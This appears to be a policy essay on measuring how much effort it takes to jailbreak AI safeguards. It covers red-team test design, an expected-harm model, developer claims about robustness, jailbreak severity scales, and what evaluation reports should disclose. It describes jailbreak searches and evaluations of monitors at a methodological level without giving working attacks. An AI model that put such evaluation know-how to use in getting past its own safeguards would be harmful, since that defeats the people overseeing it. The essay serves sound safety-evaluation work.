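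The developer starts by measuring jailbreak effort. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps toward causing harm, and red-teamers try to get them answered in any order. They may use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks bought on black markets. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the answer from the model without safeguards, then plots each tester's hours against the requests answered. Testers earn a bonus for success and can't hold shares in the company.

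Testers keep their accounts throughout the main test, but the system tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. In a separate test, a second team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

Next, the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them into a smooth function, E(r), that gives the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

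Finally, experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from each success (D), the distribution of time that novices spend on an attempt, f(t), and the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, p(t):

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the first world uses the success curve for an unguarded assistant, evidently by mistake.) The safeguards change only p:

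p_guarded(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r ÷ Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time. Novices get the same help they would get from an unguarded assistant, but later, so more of them give up before they succeed.

As an invented example, suppose 50 novices a year make an attempt, of whom 30 stop after 10 weeks, 15 after 20 and 5 after 50. Each week of work has a 0.02% chance of success with a jailbroken assistant and a 0.002% chance without the assistant. Novices must find a universal jailbreak before the assistant helps them, and they choose to work with or without it depending on which gives them better odds.

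| Weeks needed to find a jailbreak | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| 8 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| No assistant available | 0.017 | 0 |

If the developer accepts at most 0.03 added successes per year, its safeguards have to hold a novice up for about 17 weeks.

### The step that carries the extrapolation

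The red team's hours affect the calculation only through E(r), which has to cover far more time than the red team had. Suppose ten testers work for four weeks each and find nothing. This shows that four weeks weren't enough for these ten people. If a novice needed just over four weeks, the added harm would still be nearly four times the limit. Pooling the testers' 40 weeks helps somewhat. If they succeed at a constant rate, then by the rule of three the average search could still be as short as 13 weeks, and the assistant would add about 0.07 successes per year. To raise the 13 weeks to 17, the developer has to assume something the test didn't measure.

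Clymer and colleagues don't give a formula for extending the curves. In a footnote, they cite "the difficulty of performing this extrapolation" as a reason to keep testing for as long as the model is available.

The claim could still hold if testers are more skilled than novices. If a novice needs five times as long as a specialist, four weeks of unsuccessful work by specialists is equivalent to 20 weeks by novices, and the model passes. The safety case requires testers to be more competent on average than novices, but it doesn't say by how much, and nobody seems to have measured the ratio.

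Sharing has the opposite effect, because once someone posts a working jailbreak, E falls almost to zero, however unskilled the novices are. The red team may search the internet too, but before release nobody outside could have posted a jailbreak written for the new model.

Clymer and colleagues deal with this by forecasting only a month ahead. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because misuse attempts take time. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within a month of noticing it would have about two months to notice. That three-month delay depends on the simulation's settings. In the invented example with a 20-week search, a single month of free access to a jailbreak would raise the year's added successes from 0.025 to about 0.036, which is over the limit.

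The argument then depends less on the red team's curve than on how soon the developer notices a jailbreak. The developer seems more likely to notice quickly when a jailbreak spreads widely, since the developer can read the same forums as the novices. A jailbreak that its finder keeps private is harder to notice, but it also reaches fewer people.

The other inputs are no more certain. Harm is proportional to the number of attempts, so a tenfold error in that number makes the result wrong by a factor of ten, and red-teaming would not reveal the error. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also say that this kind of case is hard to make where a few requests are enough for serious harm, and they leave open what to do about harms that happen faster than a developer can respond.

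The case also does not cover attackers with more money or skill than the novice it considers. This gap matters for current models. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

### What the British principles ask for

The example follows a five-step process from UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which attackers they must stop. It then lists the safeguards, including those that block access altogether and those that keep other safeguards effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence from red teams, fixed test sets or automated attacks, with outsiders collecting or checking the evidence. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can overturn an earlier result. Finally, it argues that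 the evidence and the plan together satisfy the requirement, and preferably lets outsiders criticize the argument. The full paper, UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers.

These five steps make it harder to present a test result without saying what the test was supposed to show. But each developer writes its own requirement, so a developer that set out only to stop casual users could follow all the steps and pass.

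To make such claims comparable, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks and standard reporting of how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. Developers would judge their safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have weaker protection on another platform or for another group of customers. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would show which attackers a product's safeguards are adequate against, which a bare "no universal jailbreak found" does not. The levels are a preliminary proposal.

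### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 standard, a stricter tier of protection for more dangerous models, requires measures that make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. The requirement doesn't specify how much persistence the measures must withstand. Anthropic expected attackers to need the model's help for dozens of queries over weeks or months, but finding a jailbreak could take much less time, and someone who needed help for months might find one on the first day.

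In a later, narrower statement about Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This covers only what one search found, not what future searches might find, which is about as much as a bounded test can support. But the statement omits how much effort went into the search, and it would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak one grade below critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 provides for Risk Reports and for outside reviewers, who could ask for such details.

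OpenAI's wording has varied more. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI aimed to make attackers "spend considerable time and effort", a goal that depends on effort but doesn't specify how much. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. That claim sets no limit on the attacker's effort, and it concerns the first model OpenAI has placed in its Critical category for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the system card, OpenAI also calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". This comparison is easier to test, but it wouldn't show that Astra is robust enough.

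OpenAI bases the September claim on more than the red team. It planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, to refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky, and to run a response team around the clock. These measures could justify a stronger claim than the jailbreak tests would, but readers would need to know how much each contributes.

### Attempts at a common standard

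When Fable 5 returned to the public in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with industry partners. It grades a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade comes from the sum of four scores:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
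| Breadth | It works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain it more easily |

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of its scores sets a minimum grade, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

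The last two axes come close to measuring attacker effort. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. One that is already public gets the full score. A grade can become outdated the day someone posts the method, so it should include the date it was assigned. The scale applies only to jailbreaks that someone has found, so it can't show how thorough the search was.

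Anthropic called the scale an early draft and opened a HackerOne programme for reports of possible cyber jailbreaks. In September, OpenAI said it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system. No agreed final version appears to have come out by early December.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards instead addresses the search for jailbreaks. Version 1.0 sets out the common jailbreak techniques, and ways of combining them, that a model should withstand when someone asks for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues designed it so that a fail is more informative than a pass. A model that fails lacks defences its competitors already use, but passing shows only that a model resisted one family of attacks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says a pass is "not a certificate of safety". For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every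 attack in FAR.AI's test, even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for the model before its release.

The automated grading also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If the graders always missed a third of each jailbreak's successes, even a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be that uniform, because the graders recognized ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues reply that the comparisons between models still hold and that any universal jailbreak calls for repairs. This is a fair defence of the failing grades, but it doesn't help interpret a result of zero universal jailbreaks.

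FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a paper on evidence for the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, cites version 1.0 of the standard, a small sign of uptake.

### What the law asks for

Anthropic says it has one compliance framework for both the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces the most serious risks, including its use of outside evaluators. METR (2025) offers developers a template for the safety framework that the EU code calls for. The template's evaluation standards include qualified teams and "adequate model evaluation resources".

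How much effort a jailbreak search needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. Two weeks might be enough to show that a model resists last year's public jailbreaks, but far too little to show that specialists would need months to break it. A legal minimum number of hours would prevent very short tests, but a developer could meet it with inexperienced testers who repeat the same tricks. It would be more useful to require developers to specify the type of attacker they claim to stop and publish how much testing effort supports the claim.

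Governments also need a way to decide what a successful attack means. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how officials improvised when they feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. A government institute can't conclude from a jailbreak alone that the risk is unacceptable, because that also depends on what the jailbreak unlocks and how many people could use it. If the institute finds no jailbreak, it still can't certify the model as safe, and neither can the developer.

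### Is a bounded test enough to justify release?

A developer can release a model after a bounded test without believing that nobody will break it. If outsiders match the testers' hours every month, and every success rate was equally plausible before the test, the chance of a break within a year is 92% even after a clean result. The argument for release has to be that monitoring, bounties and fast patches will keep each break short. It works if

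time to notice + time to fix < time from jailbreak to serious harm

A novice might need months to build a weapon, which gives the developer time to respond. Someone with a working software exploit might need only hours to use it. Continued testing can help the developer notice problems sooner. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to a single launch.

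Bounties and outside reports may help less than developers hope. Gleave and colleagues point out that researchers who probe a model for harmful answers break the developer's usage policy and may lack legal protection. Confidentiality agreements can keep findings from the public, and the companies that judge a report have an incentive to play down its severity. A developer that counts on fast patching should therefore also test its response. Clymer and colleagues suggest drills before release, and the results would be worth publishing alongside the red team's findings.

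The opposing view is based on the size of the possible loss. If a successful attack could kill a million people and society accepts ten expected deaths per year from the model, the model must add less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an attack per year. No red team could demonstrate that by testing alone.

However, the test only has to support part of this figure. If experts put the added chance with an unguarded assistant at 1 in 10,000 per year, the safeguards only need to cut it tenfold to meet the limit, and a long test with a proven response might support that. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the experts' estimate, which nobody can test. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the same safeguards would leave a risk 100 times the limit. For harms on this scale, a clean red-team result is a poor reason for confidence unless independent evidence shows that few people would try or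 that most would fail even with full help.

The opposing view is clearly right about safeguards on models with released weights. The developer can never fix the copies people already have, and even a very long test of refusals that attackers can easily remove is little evidence about the risk of release. The developer instead needs an inability case, which argues that the model can't cause the harm even without safeguards and after further training by someone who wants to misuse it. It could also argue that society can withstand the misuse, an approach that Clymer and colleagues leave outside their example. Either argument has to hold for as long as people keep copies, including after better tools appear.

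A developer can limit who gets access to a model rather than release it to everyone or no one. OpenAI's staged plan for Astra reduces the number of likely attackers while the company learns how the safeguards perform. If the safeguards fail, OpenAI can withdraw access from a small group much more easily than from the public.

### What a report should disclose

Developers already have a standard, STREAM, for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports on three leading models with that standard. A report on a jailbreak search, however, needs some other details.

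| Item | What to give | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Each tester's time, including failed searches, and why they stopped | An average over successful testers looks like the typical effort |
| Queries | The total, and the number per forbidden request | Nobody can compare typed and automated attacks |
| Skill | The testers' results on similar models with similar effort | A weak team's failure looks like a strong model |
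| Access | Classifier verdicts, weights, policy wording and exemptions from bans | Readers can't tell whether outsiders would find the attack harder |
| Success standard | The requests, the pass mark and the grader's error rates | "No universal jailbreak" can hide one that just missed the mark |
| Unfinished leads | Partial bypasses, and whether testers were still making progress | A search that ran out of time looks like one that ran out of ideas |
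| Attacker | The skill, money and time of the people the claim covers | Readers apply a claim about novices to experts |
| Version | The exact system tested, and any changes since | The result describes a product that nobody can use |

With these details, a developer could write, for example: "Twelve specialists spent 1,500 hours and 400,000 queries on the release version. They saw the classifier's verdicts and faced no bans. None found a method that got the model to answer more than half of our 40 biology requests, but two were still making progress when the test ended. We expect the safeguards to delay novices with under $30,000 by at least a month, and we will reassess in four weeks." This statement is less reassuring than "robust to persistent attempts", but another team could check it.

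The report should also describe the choice of attacks. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study on how attack selection can make evaluations of monitors misleading. Those monitors watch for misbehaviour by AI systems, not by users, but a red team that tries only the attacks it expects to fail would mislead readers in the same way.

Some of these details would help attackers, especially the unfinished leads. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public version could still include the number of open leads and how far the testers got with the best one, without describing the method.
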